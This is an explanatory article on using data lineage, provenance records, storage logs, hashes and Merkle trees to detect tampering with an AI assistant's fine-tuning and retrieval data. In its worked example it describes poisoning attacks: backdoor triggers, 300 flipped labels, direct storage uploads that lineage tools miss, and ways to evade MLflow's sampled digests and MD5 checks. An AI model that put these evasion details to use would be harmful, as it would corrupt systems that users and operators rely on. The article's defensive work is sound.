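# Data lineage tracking for detecting improper changes to AI training and retrieval data

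## Data lineage and the changes it is meant to catch

Data lineage is the record of where a piece of data came from, which steps changed it, and which people or programs carried out those steps. Banks keep such records to trace a figure in a report back to the accounts behind it, and scientists keep them so that others can repeat an analysis. In artificial intelligence, lineage also matters for security. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the system's logic. The US National Security Agency gives this reasoning in *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance it issued with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends tracking the origin of data partly because the trail helps identify where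 maliciously modified data came from.

Data lineage tracking relies on the idea that if every change to the data leaves a trace, tampering leaves one too. How far this holds depends on much more than having a record.

### A support assistant and its data

Suppose a company selling home routers runs an assistant that answers customers' questions. The assistant is a language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. An outside developer did the original training, using a very large body of text to adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) in small steps so that its predictions improved. The finished model no longer uses that text directly, and the text affects its answers only through the weights.

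The company then fine-tuned the model, meaning it trained the model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. This dataset has 1,048,576 (2^20) records, each pairing a customer's question with a good answer. A data engineer extracted the records from old support tickets, and contractors labelled them and rewrote the weaker answers.

Model weights are poorly suited to storing facts that change, such as the refund policy, so the company uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) for those. When a customer asks a question, a search program picks the few most relevant passages from a database of 20,000 documents and gives them to the language model, along with the question, to use in its answer. Editing a document can therefore change the next answer that draws on it, without any new training.

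Tampering affects training data and retrieval data differently. An altered training record has no effect until the next fine-tuning run, but that run changes the model's weights, and correcting the record afterward does not undo the change. An altered retrieval document can cause damage within a minute, but it stops doing so as soon as someone restores the text.

Data poisoning is the alteration of data that an AI system learns from or retrieves so that the system misbehaves as the attacker wishes. Someone who slips a fraudulent web address into the answers about refunds is poisoning the assistant. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor in a model, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The assistant might answer normally for months, then tell a customer to switch off the router's firewall when a message contains a certain odd product code. Ordinary testing will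 probably miss this because the testers do not know the code.

The company can use two basic cryptographic tools against such changes. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same one, so the company can hash the refund policy today, hash it again next month, and compare the results to see whether it has changed. A digital signature connects contents to a person or organisation. The signer hashes the file and transforms the result with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key approved exactly those contents. Neither tool shows whether the contents are true or safe to train on.

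### Lineage, provenance and integrity

Provenance is a thing's origin and history, and lineage is the part of that history that traces how it was derived, step by step. For example, the refund policy's provenance includes the fact that it came from the legal department, while its lineage is the chain from the department's draft, through a format converter, to the passage in the database. Usage varies, and *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009), a survey of the database research, treats the two words as synonyms.

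Data integrity is a different property, which Shirey (2007) defines in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* as data not having been altered, destroyed or lost through accident or unauthorised action. He adds that the term covers whether the values have stayed the same, not whether they are correct or their source is trustworthy. He also says that an integrity mechanism can detect and report a change, which is different from preventing it.

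The NSA guidance uses "integrity" more loosely. It borrows a definition from the US intelligence community, in which integrity is the degree to which people can trust data because of its provenance, its lineage and its conformance with business rules. That may be convenient for a policy document, but it is less helpful to an investigator, who needs to know which of these properties failed, since one can fail without the others. For example, an archive of support dialogues from an anonymous forum may be intact, with a hash that still matches the one posted beside it, even though its origin is unknown. The refund policy has a known origin even if someone has edited it since the legal department delivered it.

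### From database queries to a web standard

The formal study of lineage began with databases. In their survey, Cheney and colleagues explain that people used to trust a database because competent staff controlled it centrally. That reason disappeared once data was copied and merged online with nobody in charge of the whole, so researchers wanted each result to come with its own evidence. In an early formal version, which they credit to Cui and colleagues, every row in a query's result comes with the set of input rows that contributed to it.

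The survey illustrates this with a travel portal. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, another lists tours, and a query asks for every agency that offers a boat tour. HarborCruz is in the result because of its row in the agency table, t2, and the row for its only boat tour, t7, so its lineage is {t2, t7}. BayTours has the agency row t1 and two boat tour rows, t5 and t6, so its lineage is {t1, t5, t6}.

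BayTours would stay in the result if t5 were deleted, because t1 and t6 are enough, but that second set does not show this. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes why-provenance, which keeps the alternatives separate, from where-provenance, which tracks where values were copied from. The why-provenance of BayTours is {{t1, t5}, {t1, t6}}, where each inner set is a "witness", a group of input rows sufficient to put the row in the output. The where-provenance of the phone number next to BayTours is only the phone cell of t1.

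These kinds of provenance answer different questions about an improper change. If the phone number is wrong, where-provenance identifies the cell to inspect. If BayTours does not belong in the list, each witness must contain a false row, so either t1 is false or t5 and t6 both are. The lineage set alone would not support that inference. A provenance record also depends on how the query computes its result, as well as on the data. If the query is rewritten to take the agency's name from the tour table, the output stays the same but the where-provenance of the name changes.

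For the support assistant, a log can list the passages that the search program fetched for a question, since they form a small, definite set. Fine-tuning uses all 1,048,576 records, and any of them may affect the weights, so the model's lineage is the entire dataset. That is correct but of little use for explaining one bad answer. Inferring the responsible records from the model's behaviour, rather than looking them up, is a different technique called traceback. In practice, pipelines tend to record less than a log could hold. According to *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), current pipelines have no principled mechanism for determining what happens to each data point as it passes through the stages.

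Databases were only one of the places where people recorded provenance, and different systems used different formats. On 30 April 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a common model under the name PROV. The core of W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) consists of three notions:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a dataset or a printed book.
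- An activity is something that happens over a period of time and acts upon or with entities.
- An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

Named relations connect them, always in the past tense, because a provenance record is about what has already happened. In these terms the support assistant looks like this:

| From | Relation | To |
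|---|---|---|
| Answer to a customer | wasGeneratedBy | Answering session |
| Answering session | used | Fine-tuned model |
| Answering session | used | Refund policy, version 2 |
| Refund policy, version 2 | wasDerivedFrom | Refund policy, version 1 |
| Refund policy, version 2 | wasGeneratedBy | Editing session |
| Editing session | wasAssociatedWith | Help-centre editor |
| Fine-tuned model | wasGeneratedBy | Fine-tuning run |
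| Fine-tuning run | used | Base model |
| Fine-tuning run | used | Set of 1,048,576 records |
| Set of 1,048,576 records | wasGeneratedBy | Cleaning job |
| Cleaning job | used | Export of old tickets |
| Cleaning job | wasAssociatedWith | Data engineer |
| Data engineer | actedOnBehalfOf | The company |

The arrows in the graph point from later items to earlier ones, so an investigator starts at the bad answer and follows them back. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart and follows the record to the man who compiled the chart and the government dataset he used. Under the PROV convention, each revision is a new entity. Version 2 of the refund policy does not replace version 1 in the graph, so investigators can compare them to detect changes.

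The graph can also continue past the answer. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for a chain that runs from source data through retrieval and inference to a decision, an action and its effects. This longer chain would be the relevant one for an assistant that issues refunds as well as explaining them.

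In any such graph, a record that something was used does not prove that it influenced the result. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint even though the painter used it. Likewise, a model may be given a passage that makes no difference to its answer. The more serious limitation is that PROV captures someone's account of what happened, according to the documentation of prov, a Python library for such records. Two people can file conflicting accounts that are both valid PROV. If an intruder edits the refund policy directly in storage, without using the editing tool, every row of the table above stays the same, and the row for version 2 now refers to a text that the database no longer contains.

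### Proper and improper changes

Most changes to data are legitimate. The company's editors revise documents all the time, and people would soon ignore an alarm that went off at every revision. The company wants to detect improper changes, but the standard definitions differ slightly on what those are. In the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the usual test under *data integrity* is whether anyone altered the data "in an unauthorized manner". The entry for integrity in general also includes a definition from US law, which, as NIST quotes it, refers to "improper" modification or destruction. The second test is broader, and it is better for AI data because people authorized to edit a dataset can still corrupt it.

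An improper change is an addition, edit, deletion or relabelling of data that nobody authorised, or one that a person had the authority to make but made in order to corrupt the system. Changes therefore fall into four groups, according to whether they were authorised and whether they are harmful.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | An editor shortens the refund period from 30 days to 14 on the day the company's policy changes. | A contractor with the right to rewrite answers plants a backdoor in 300 of the fine-tuning records. |
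| Unauthorised | An engineer corrects a misspelt product name directly in the database and skips the required review. | An intruder replaces the support phone number in a help article with his own. |

Both unauthorised changes are improper, even the engineer's spelling correction. The intruder could bypass the review the same way the engineer did, and when the change is checked, nobody knows yet that it is harmless.

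The cell for authorised and harmful changes is difficult because it also includes honest mistakes. The NSA guidance gives the example of an upstream pipeline that switches a measurement from miles to kilometres. It lists this as a cause of data drift, a growing mismatch between the data a model receives in operation and the data it was trained on, and treats drift separately from poisoning. Such a switch can do serious damage, but it is an error rather than an improper change because nobody meant to corrupt the data. In the lineage record, it may look exactly like the contractor's sabotage, with a valid account, a permitted activity and a new version.

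This is an old problem in accounting, where the greatest risk often comes from people with authorised access. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, argued that integrity comes first in commercial data processing, whereas military computer security had concentrated on secrecy. Their proposal, as NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises it, combined an audit trail with "well-formed transactions" (users may change data only through approved procedures) and separation of duties. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* illustrates separation of duties with a warehouse, where nobody who enters new stock into the system should also check stock out, since one person doing both could adjust the two entries to match. For the assistant, the equivalent rule is that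 the contractor who rewrites an answer does not approve it. To get an improper change approved, she would then need an accomplice or an inattentive reviewer. The rule does make the cell smaller, but it relies on the second person's judgement, and the audit trail shows only that this person signed.

Lineage is therefore direct evidence of whether a change was authorised, but only indirect evidence of whether it was harmful. Authorisation depends on who made the change, what they did and what the rules allowed. A PROV record contains the first two, as agents and activities, and a simple program can compare them with a list of permissions. The record has no field for harm, which appears later, in the behaviour of the trained model or in what happens to a customer who follows its advice. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) argues that provenance for machine-generated training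 examples can support audits and policy enforcement, but does not on its own establish whether keeping or removing an example improves a later model. The NSA guidance similarly warns that content credentials, which are cryptographically protected notes on a media file's origin and edits, do not by themselves show whether the content is true.

The indirect connection is still useful. If a tester happens to find one of the contractor's 300 records, the company can use lineage to trace everything else she touched and every model trained on those records. A record's origin also provides weaker evidence, since a record from an anonymous forum deserves more suspicion than one from the company's own tickets. But someone has to find the first bad record, or form the suspicion, by other means.

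### Six conditions for an all-clear

To conclude from its lineage records that nobody has tampered with the assistant's data, the company would need a baseline, which is a recorded state of the dataset to compare with later states. It would also have to establish that six conditions hold.

1. Capture: every change to the data leaves a record. This fails if an engineer can edit the storage by a route that the recording software does not cover.
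2. Exact identification: the record identifies the exact contents. A label such as "refund policy, version 2" can end up attached to two different texts, whereas a hash of the text cannot.
3. Protected record: nobody can rewrite the record unnoticed. An intruder who alters a document and also its stored hash leaves a pair that matches perfectly.
4. Same data used: the data that the company checked is the data that the system trained on or retrieved. A clean check of the master copy is worth little if the fine-tuning run read a different copy on another server.
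5. Sound judgement: someone, or some set of rules, can tell proper changes from improper ones. Without this the contractor's 300 rewrites pass as a normal week's work.
6. Sound baseline: the data was sound when the company first recorded it. Hashing a poisoned record preserves the poison exactly.

If all six conditions hold and the checks find nothing objectionable, the data the system used contains no improper change. Any improper change since the baseline would have left a record (capture) of the exact contents (identification) that was still readable (protection). That record would have been about the data actually in use, and someone would have recognised the change as improper. The sound baseline rules out earlier improper changes.

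Engineers can do a lot about capture, identification, protection and the match between checked and used data, and most technical work addresses these. For protection, the NSA guidance recommends a signed, append-only ledger of changes, so that no single party can manipulate the data undetected. A tree of hashes can condense the fingerprints of all 1,048,576 records into a single value. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review on running machine learning in production, gives particular attention to the match with the data in use. It says that reliable lineage requires showing that the datasets, code, configurations and models that passed validation correspond to the ones in deployment. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) addresses the same match with cryptographic proofs about the training run itself, but acknowledges that verifying training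 is "hollow" without credible claims about the data. Judgement and baseline are harder to engineer, because they depend on knowing what the data ought to be.

An alarm depends on far fewer conditions than an all-clear does. If the refund policy no longer matches its stored hash, then either the document or the record has changed, even if several of the other conditions fail. The cause may be trivial, such as a converter that altered the line endings, but there is something definite to investigate. The NSA guidance recommends that an organisation abort a training run when the database fails its certificate check, and then audit the whole database. The absence of an alarm is much harder to interpret, because it could mean that the data is sound or that there was an unrecorded edit, a forged log or a poisoned baseline.

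The all-clear depends on all six conditions holding. If the company were 95 per cent confident in each condition, and the conditions were independent, it could be only about 74 per cent confident in all six together (0.95 to the sixth power). Against a capable attacker they are not independent, because an intruder with administrator rights can break several at once by switching off the recording, rewriting the log and swapping the training copy.

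## How lineage is captured, and which changes escape it

Most lineage tools collect information about the programs that handle data rather than about the data itself. This works as long as every change goes through a program the tool covers. Whether every change leaves a record therefore depends on where the tool collects its information. Some tools read the text of queries and code, some receive messages from pipelines as they run, some rely on calls that programmers put into training scripts, and some record file operations inside the operating system.

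### Reading queries and code

Much company data sits in database tables, which people usually change with SQL, a query language. An SQL query normally names the tables it reads and the table it writes, so a program can work out the lineage from the query's text alone.

To trace lineage, DataHub, an open-source catalogue of a company's data, takes a query from the database's log and parses it into a tree that represents its grammar. It then looks up which columns each table has. DataHub's *SQL Lineage* explains that without this information, a parser cannot determine where the columns came from, for instance when a query selects every column of two joined tables. The program then matches each name in the query to a particular table and column, and traces each output column back to the columns that supplied it.

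In its own benchmarks, DataHub reports 97 to 99 per cent accuracy for this parser. If that figure counts whole queries, 1 to 3 per cent of queries have missing or wrong lineage. That is good enough for finding out which reports depend on a table, but less reassuring against an attacker, who can choose a query the parser handles wrongly. The documentation lists constructs the parser does not support, including multi-statement scripts and functions that return tables. If a table's name is determined only when the query runs, the parser may produce no lineage for that query.

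DataHub's column-level lineage also leaves out columns that a query uses only to filter rows. Suppose the router company builds its fine-tuning set by taking the question and answer from every ticket whose "approved" column equals 1. The lineage would include the question and answer columns but not "approved", even though editing "approved" changes which tickets the model is trained on.

Lineage is harder to infer from ordinary program code than from SQL. Cloudera Octopai, a commercial lineage tool, can infer it from notebooks, which are documents that mix code with notes and results. Cloudera says several things limit the tool's results, including queries that other code generates, user-defined functions, indirect writes, and loops that write files. Such loops are common in scripts that prepare training data.

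### Events from running pipelines

A pipeline can also report what it does while it runs. OpenLineage is an open standard for these reports, and its *Object Model* defines three kinds of object in them. A job is a defined piece of work, such as the support company's cleaning script. A run is one execution of the job. A dataset is a discrete collection of data, typically a table or a file in cloud storage, and its name comes from its physical location.

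When the cleaning script starts, the software around it sends a START message with the job's name, the time and a new identifier for the run. When the script finishes, the software sends a COMPLETE message with the same identifier. Either message can list the input and output datasets, and the receiving server combines the details. The standard's reference implementation of this server is Marquez, which is open source. The next day, the fine-tuning run lists the cleaned dataset as its input. Because the dataset's name matches the cleaning job's output, the server can draw the chain from the old tickets to the fine-tuned model.

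Extra fields, called facets, carry details such as the version of the job's source code, the text of a query, or the number of rows and bytes written. Originally, a message listed inputs and outputs without linking them, so a server might link every input to every output. Three inputs and two outputs would then produce six links, some of them possibly false. A newer lineage facet lists the actual links. Under OpenLineage, receivers should not infer all the combinations when this facet is present.

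A pipeline sends these messages only if someone has connected its software to the standard or to a similar system. Anyscale, which sells a platform for running AI workloads, offers a plugin that captures lineage for datasets read through the Ray Data library and for models and files logged or loaded through MLflow. For Ray Data, the plugin sends messages only when the program actually loads the dataset. A script that opened the same files with another library would presumably send none.

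Lineage reports can also get lost. Apache Atlas, a catalogue unrelated to Intel's Atlas framework, uses a "hook", a piece of code that runs inside the database engine and reports each operation. For the Hive database, Apache Atlas' *Hive Atlas Bridge* recommends sending these reports in the background so that queries do not have to wait for them. By default, the hook retries a failed report three times. A query can therefore change a table even if its report never arrives. An attacker who can block the network route between the database and the catalogue could stop the reports without tampering with either system.

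### Experiment trackers and orchestrators

Machine-learning teams often keep a separate record of each training run in an experiment tracker, such as MLflow or Weights & Biases, which stores the run's settings, results and datasets so that people can compare runs. For a dataset, MLflow records the name, digest (a hash) and source, and optionally the column structure and summary statistics.

In MLflow's examples, the programmer creates a dataset object and calls a function, `log_input`, to attach it to the run. If the programmer forgets the call, the tracker has no entry for the data. If the script logs one table and trains on another, the entry is wrong. In Weights & Biases, a script likewise calls functions to record the files it uses and produces. Even when the entry is accurate, the recorded source may not reproduce the dataset if someone transformed the data before logging it, as Databricks'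 *Log Inputs* warns.

Kubeflow is an orchestrator, a program that starts the steps of a pipeline in order and passes files between them. Because it handles these transfers itself, it can record the files without a special call in each script. But a step's own code can also download a file from a web address. That download doesn't go through Kubeflow, so this method doesn't record it. In describing its connector for the data-processing engine Spark, Cloudera argues that lineage tracking should require no action from users or developers, because the record has gaps when they don't act.

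### Recording inside the operating system

Every program that opens or writes a file must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system. CamFlow and Linux Provenance Modules record lineage there. *Data Provenance*, part of a security guide by the research organisation RAND, lists both among the tools for tracking the provenance of AI data.

When a program asks to write to a file, the kernel first checks that it has permission. Code attached at about the same point then records which process made the request and for which file. If a script reads the ticket export and later writes the label file, the record links the export to the process and the process to the label file, without any change to the script. The code also records when an engineer opens the label file in a text editor on that server, which pipeline events and experiment trackers would miss.

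But the kernel records only that a process wrote to a file, not which customer, label or training run the write involved. If a process read fifty files before writing one, all fifty are possible ancestors. Databases are worse, because one server process carries out everyone's changes, so the contractor's edit looks like anyone else's in the file-level record. The recording also covers only machines on which the company has installed it. If an intruder uploads a file to rented cloud storage from his own laptop, the write happens on the cloud provider's computers, which the recording doesn't cover.

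### What 300 flipped labels would leave behind

The level at which a tool records lineage matters as much as the method. Suppose contractors label each of the 1,048,576 fine-tuning records 1 if the assistant may answer the question itself, or 0 if it should pass the customer to a person. Someone with a valid account flips 300 of the labels, or about 0.03 per cent.

A table-level record can at best show which account wrote to the labels table and when. A routine correction of two labels would look the same as an improper change.

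Column-level lineage could show whether a change affected the labels or the questions and answers, but it may not record the change at all. Unity Catalog, the catalogue in Databricks' widely used data platform, automatically captures lineage for queries run on the platform, according to Databricks' *Lineage in Unity Catalog*. However, its column records only cover events that have a source, so inserting explicit values into a column leaves no entry, according to Databricks' *Lineage system tables reference*. A practitioner's guide, *instrumenting lineage from scratch with unity catalog* (2026), warns that UPDATE, DELETE and INSERT VALUES statements create no lineage links, and that MERGE statements create them only after someone changes a setting.

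An instruction that sets 300 labels to 1 draws on no other table, so a tool built to show which table feeds which has no link to record. Databricks can record write-only events at the table level, with a target and no source, so the label change might appear there, but according to its documentation, the lineage tables hold only a subset of reads and writes. If the change does appear, its entry may include a statement identifier that leads to the full text of the query, which would list the 300 records. Databricks fills in that identifier only for queries run on some of its computing services.

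Replacing one digit with another in the label file changes its contents but not its size or row count. OpenLineage's output statistics consist of figures like these, so they would match the previous run's exactly. A digest should differ if it covers the changed rows. MLflow describes its standard digest as based on content and structure, but the digest of a "metadata-only" dataset covers only the name, source and column structure, so no edit to the data can change it.

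When a company tests its model on a large evaluation dataset, MLflow hashes only a sample of the rows, which its source code takes from the beginning and end of the data. If the sample were 100 rows from each end of a dataset the size of the company's, 300 flips scattered at random would have a 94 per cent chance of all falling outside it. An attacker who had read the code could guarantee this by changing only rows in the middle.

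Only record-level lineage would list the 300 labels with their old and new values and the account responsible. Keeping it for every record at every step produces a lot of data. A pipeline with five steps would create 5,242,880 entries each time the company rebuilt the dataset. A log of edits alone would have only 300 entries in this case, but someone has to build it into the labelling tool. LIFEDATA, a research framework described in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, does something close to this by storing annotation activities and annotators' details alongside versions of the dataset. This focus is unusual. The review sorted 44 studies by the stages they address and placed one at data labelling, compared with dozens of entries for deployment.

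### What current tools cover

| Tool | What it records | Finest level | Is capture automatic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLineage with Marquez | Jobs, runs and datasets that pipelines report | Column | Yes, where the pipeline software has an integration |
| DataHub | Links between tables, reports and pipelines, partly from query text | Column | Yes for many databases, by hand or by custom code elsewhere |
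| Apache Atlas | Operations in Hive, Spark and other connected engines | Column | Yes, through hooks in those engines |
| Unity Catalog | Queries, jobs, notebooks and model versions on Databricks | Column | Yes for most activity on the platform, by hand for outside systems |
| MLflow | Each training run and the datasets logged with it | Whole dataset | Usually needs a call in the training script |

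None of them routinely tracks individual records, and automatic capture has gaps. In version 1.3.0, DataHub's *Automatic Lineage Extraction* lists no automatic lineage for local files, S3 (Amazon's cloud storage), Google Cloud Storage, MLflow, Elasticsearch or MongoDB. The last two can hold documents for retrieval. Users can add the links by hand, but the automatic coverage is mostly for business databases and reporting tools, while AI datasets are often plain files.

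An older edition of the Apache Atlas documentation lists creating tables and inserting rows among the operations that the Hive hook captures, but not updating or deleting rows. For Spark, Cloudera's *Spark metadata collection* explains that Atlas represents any files involved as file system paths, so a dataset split across many files appears as a set of locations. Even in Unity Catalog, links to outside systems must be added manually, and Microsoft's *external lineage* notes that these links do not appear in the tables that a company would search with a program.

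Some changes are recorded but hard to find later. If a query refers to an external table by its storage path, Databricks records the path instead of the table's name, so a search by name misses the write. Renaming a table also breaks its recorded history. The searchable lineage tables keep events for 395 days by default, so if a tester finds a backdoor 14 months after someone planted it, the entry will be gone from those tables, though the graph in Databricks' user interface keeps everything since September 2024.

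### Writes outside the pipeline

Most of these tools miss a direct edit to the stored file. On Monday, the cleaning job writes the label file to cloud storage and reports it as its output. On Tuesday, someone with a storage password or access key downloads the file, flips 300 labels and uploads it again under the same name. No job runs, so no pipeline reports the change. On Wednesday, the fine-tuning run reads the file and reports its name as an input. The name matches Monday's output, so the lineage server links the two.

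The graph now shows the cleaning job, the dataset and the fine-tuning run in the right order. The job did write a file with that name, and the run did read a file with that name, but the graph doesn't include Tuesday's upload. OpenLineage states the underlying assumption that a lineage server receives information about datasets from the jobs that run. *Databricks Data Lineage*, a guide from Atlan, which sells a competing catalogue, says Databricks' lineage does not capture direct operations on cloud storage through the providers' software development kits.

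If the storage system numbers its versions, OpenLineage messages can include the number, which gives one clue to an unrecorded change. Monday's job would report writing version 7 and Wednesday's run would report reading version 8, with no record of a job that wrote version 8. This only helps if both integrations report the version numbers and somebody compares them. A server that joins datasets by name will link Monday's job to Wednesday's run whether or not the numbers match.

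OpenLineage's developers have recognised that data can change without a job. Obuchowski (2022), in *RunEvent-less Metadata Emission*, proposed letting systems report on a dataset without a run. The standard now has three types of event, but support for them varies. SnapLogic, which makes software for connecting business systems, implements only the type that describes runs. Dataset events also have to be sent by some program, and an intruder uploading data has no reason to send one.

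The number of legitimate routes around the main pipeline is also growing, and lineage software has to cover each new one. Atlan's *databricks unity catalog limitations* reports that outside programs can now read, create and write to certain Databricks-managed tables through a standard interface. Databricks limits this access by controlling which storage locations those programs can reach.

### Exposed credentials

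An outsider needs the right password or key to make such an edit, and security researchers have repeatedly found these exposed in public. In September 2023 the cloud security company Wiz reported that Microsoft AI researchers had published a download link for image-recognition models on the code-sharing site GitHub. The link contained an access token, a string of characters that gives its holder certain rights. This token gave full control over an entire storage account with 38 terabytes of data, although downloaders only needed permission to read the models. The link had been public for nearly three years. Wiz noted that an attacker could have copied private files and overwritten the models, and that administrators had no central list of such tokens to check.

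Three months later, Lasso Security, a language-model security company, described a search for access tokens left in public code on GitHub and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and datasets. It found 1,681 valid tokens, of which 655 allowed writing as well as reading. Some belonged to the accounts of well-known AI organisations. Anyone with a token that gave write access to a dataset could have used the owner's account to replace data that other people download for training. A lineage tool on the downloader's side would have recorded the correct name and publisher for the altered dataset.

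Sometimes an attacker doesn't need a password. In January 2025, Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet. Anyone who found it had full control over database operations. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats, which are the same kind of material as the router company's old support tickets.

In all three cases, the researchers documented access but did not report that an attacker had altered training data. This offers limited reassurance, because lineage records tend to omit edits made through an exposed key.

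### Blocking or recording every write

A company can make the pipeline the only way to change a label file. It gives write permission for the file to one service account, which only the pipeline uses, and read permission to everyone else. It also replaces permanent keys with credentials that expire after an hour. An intruder then can't upload an altered file directly without taking over the service account or an administrator's account.

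Requiring changes to go through the pipeline takes little computing power, but it slows people down. An engineer who notices a wrong support number at midnight has to send the correction through the pipeline instead of editing the document directly. Most companies therefore keep an emergency account, whose use needs to be logged separately. The pipeline's account also becomes a more valuable target, because the system treats changes made with it as normal.

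The other response is to record writes at the storage layer, which every write has to reach. Cloud providers can log each request to read or write a file, whichever program sent it. These logs can also have gaps. Amazon describes delivery of its basic S3 access logs as "best effort", so an entry can be late or missing. Wiz noted that Microsoft's customers had to switch on logging for each storage account and pay for it. Keeping the old contents too takes more space, because cloud storage generally replaces a whole file even when one digit changes. If the label data were part of a single 2-gigabyte file that the company revised every day, a year of versions would take 730 gigabytes.

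On the company's own servers, recording in the kernel closes the gap with a modest slowdown. *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel* (Bates et al., 2015), which presented Linux Provenance Modules, reports a slowdown of as little as 2.7 per cent. That is its best figure, and both the slowdown and the size of the log depend on how often a program accesses files. Suppose the company kept each of its 1,048,576 training records in a separate file, and opening, reading and closing a file each added a 200-byte entry to the log. One pass through the data would add about 630 megabytes, whereas reading the same records from one large file would add far less. CamFlow lets users limit what it records for this reason, but changes to whatever they exclude can go unrecorded.

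Storage logs are most useful when combined with the lineage graph. A program can check whether each write in the storage log matches a pipeline run recorded in the graph as outputting the same file at the same time. Tuesday's upload would stand out because it has no matching run, even though the intruder used a valid key. An intruder who had stolen the pipeline's own credentials could still evade this check by uploading the altered file while the nightly cleaning job was running.

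## Detecting altered contents with hashes and dataset versions

A stored hash would reveal Tuesday's upload, which no pipeline reported to the lineage graph. On Monday, the cleaning job hashes the label file and includes the hash in its lineage report. On Wednesday, the fine-tuning script hashes the file before reading it and compares the two values. They differ, which shows that the file changed between the two jobs. With the hash, the record identifies the file's exact contents, as the second condition for an all-clear requires.

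The comparison can also reveal a change by an intruder who uploads with the pipeline's own credentials during the nightly job, as long as the job computes the hash from the data in its memory. If the job reads the file back from storage first, it may hash the intruder's version and record that hash as correct.

### Names, dates and counts

Other ways of identifying a file are much weaker. The altered label file keeps its old name, size and row count. The modification date is also unreliable, because rerunning the cleaning job gives an identical file a new date, and on an ordinary file system anyone who can write to a file can also restore its old date.

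SHA-256, a common hash function, computes a 32-byte hash from a file of any size. Finding an altered file with the same hash by trial and error would take about 2^256 attempts. An ordinary processor can hash a 2-gigabyte file in a few seconds.

A hash can reveal changes only in the data it covers. Of the rows in an evaluation dataset, MLflow hashes only the first five and the last five, and it skips any value whose type it cannot hash.

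### A Merkle tree over the training records

A hash of the whole file shows that something changed, but not which of the 1,048,576 records to inspect. The company could store a separate hash for each record, but that list would take up about 34 megabytes, and an outsider would need all of it to check one record against a single published value. A Merkle tree removes the need for the full list by hashing the record hashes in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one hash is left.

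Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define such a tree for public logs of website certificates, and the same construction works for any list of records. If H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings of bytes, the formulas are:

- Leaf hash = H(0x00 ‖ record)
- Parent hash = H(0x01 ‖ left child ‖ right child)

The company starts with 1,048,576 leaf hashes. Hashing neighbouring pairs together gives 524,288 parent hashes, doing the same with those gives 262,144, and after 20 rounds a single hash remains, called the root. The whole tree contains 2,097,151 hashes, which take up about 67 megabytes with SHA-256. The root is only 32 bytes, but it changes if any record changes.

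The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish records from parent nodes. Without them, an attacker could join two neighbouring leaf hashes and present the resulting 64 bytes as a record. This false record would have the same hash as the real parent, so the altered dataset would have the same root hash as the original.

The tree also lets someone prove that one record belongs to the dataset without revealing the rest. In Laurie and colleagues' example with seven records, the proof for the fourth record consists of three hashes. The checker hashes the fourth record and combines the result with the leaf hash of the third, then with the hash covering the first two records, and finally with the hash covering the last three. If the final hash equals the root, the record is in the tree.

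A proof for the company's dataset needs one hash per level, which makes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. An auditor who has the root can check one support dialogue without receiving the other 1,048,575, which may contain private information about other customers. The proof includes the leaf hash of the neighbouring record, so someone who guessed that record's contents could confirm the guess. Adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

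To find an altered record, the company compares the stored tree with a newly built one. If someone has changed one label, the roots differ, so a program compares the hashes just below them. If the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, it can ignore the 524,288 records on the left. It repeats this on the right-hand side, halving the number of candidates each time, and reaches the altered record 20 levels down after at most 41 comparisons. For 300 altered records, the search follows up to 300 paths and makes no more than about 12,000 comparisons.

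The program still has to read and hash every record to build the new tree, and the company must have kept the old one. With only the old root, the program can tell that something changed but not where. Insertions also cause problems when the program compares records by position. If someone adds a record at the beginning, every other record moves by one place, and the program finds differences almost everywhere.

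One solution is to split data into chunks at points determined by its contents. After an insertion, the later boundaries move with the data, so the later chunks keep their hashes. Epic Games' *The Lore Version Control System* describes a tool that splits some large files this way, so an edit in a multi-gigabyte file affects only the chunks around it.

### Content addresses and version numbers

A Merkle tree locates an altered record, but the company needs a copy of the old version to see what the record used to contain. Data versioning tools keep such copies. Some tools number the versions, and others name each version by a hash of its contents, called a content address. According to lecture notes from Princeton University, content addresses need to be short, different for different contents, and always the same for the same contents.

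DVC (Data Version Control) works alongside Git, the version-control program that most software developers use. According to DVC's *Internal Directories and Files*, the tool normally computes a 32-character hash from a file's contents and stores the file under that hash. For a directory, it writes a list of the files' names and hashes, then hashes the list. Git stores a small text file containing the hash instead of the data itself, so a Git commit (a saved state of the project) can identify the exact data used.

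The hash is MD5, the only algorithm DVC currently supports. The developers of Dune, a build system that also stores files by hash, warn that people can "manufacture hash collisions on purpose" with a weak hash like MD5. A collision is a pair of different files with the same hash. An outsider still can't feasibly alter an existing file without changing its MD5 hash, but a contractor who creates the data could prepare a clean file and a poisoned file with the same hash, submit the clean one for review, and later swap in the poisoned one.

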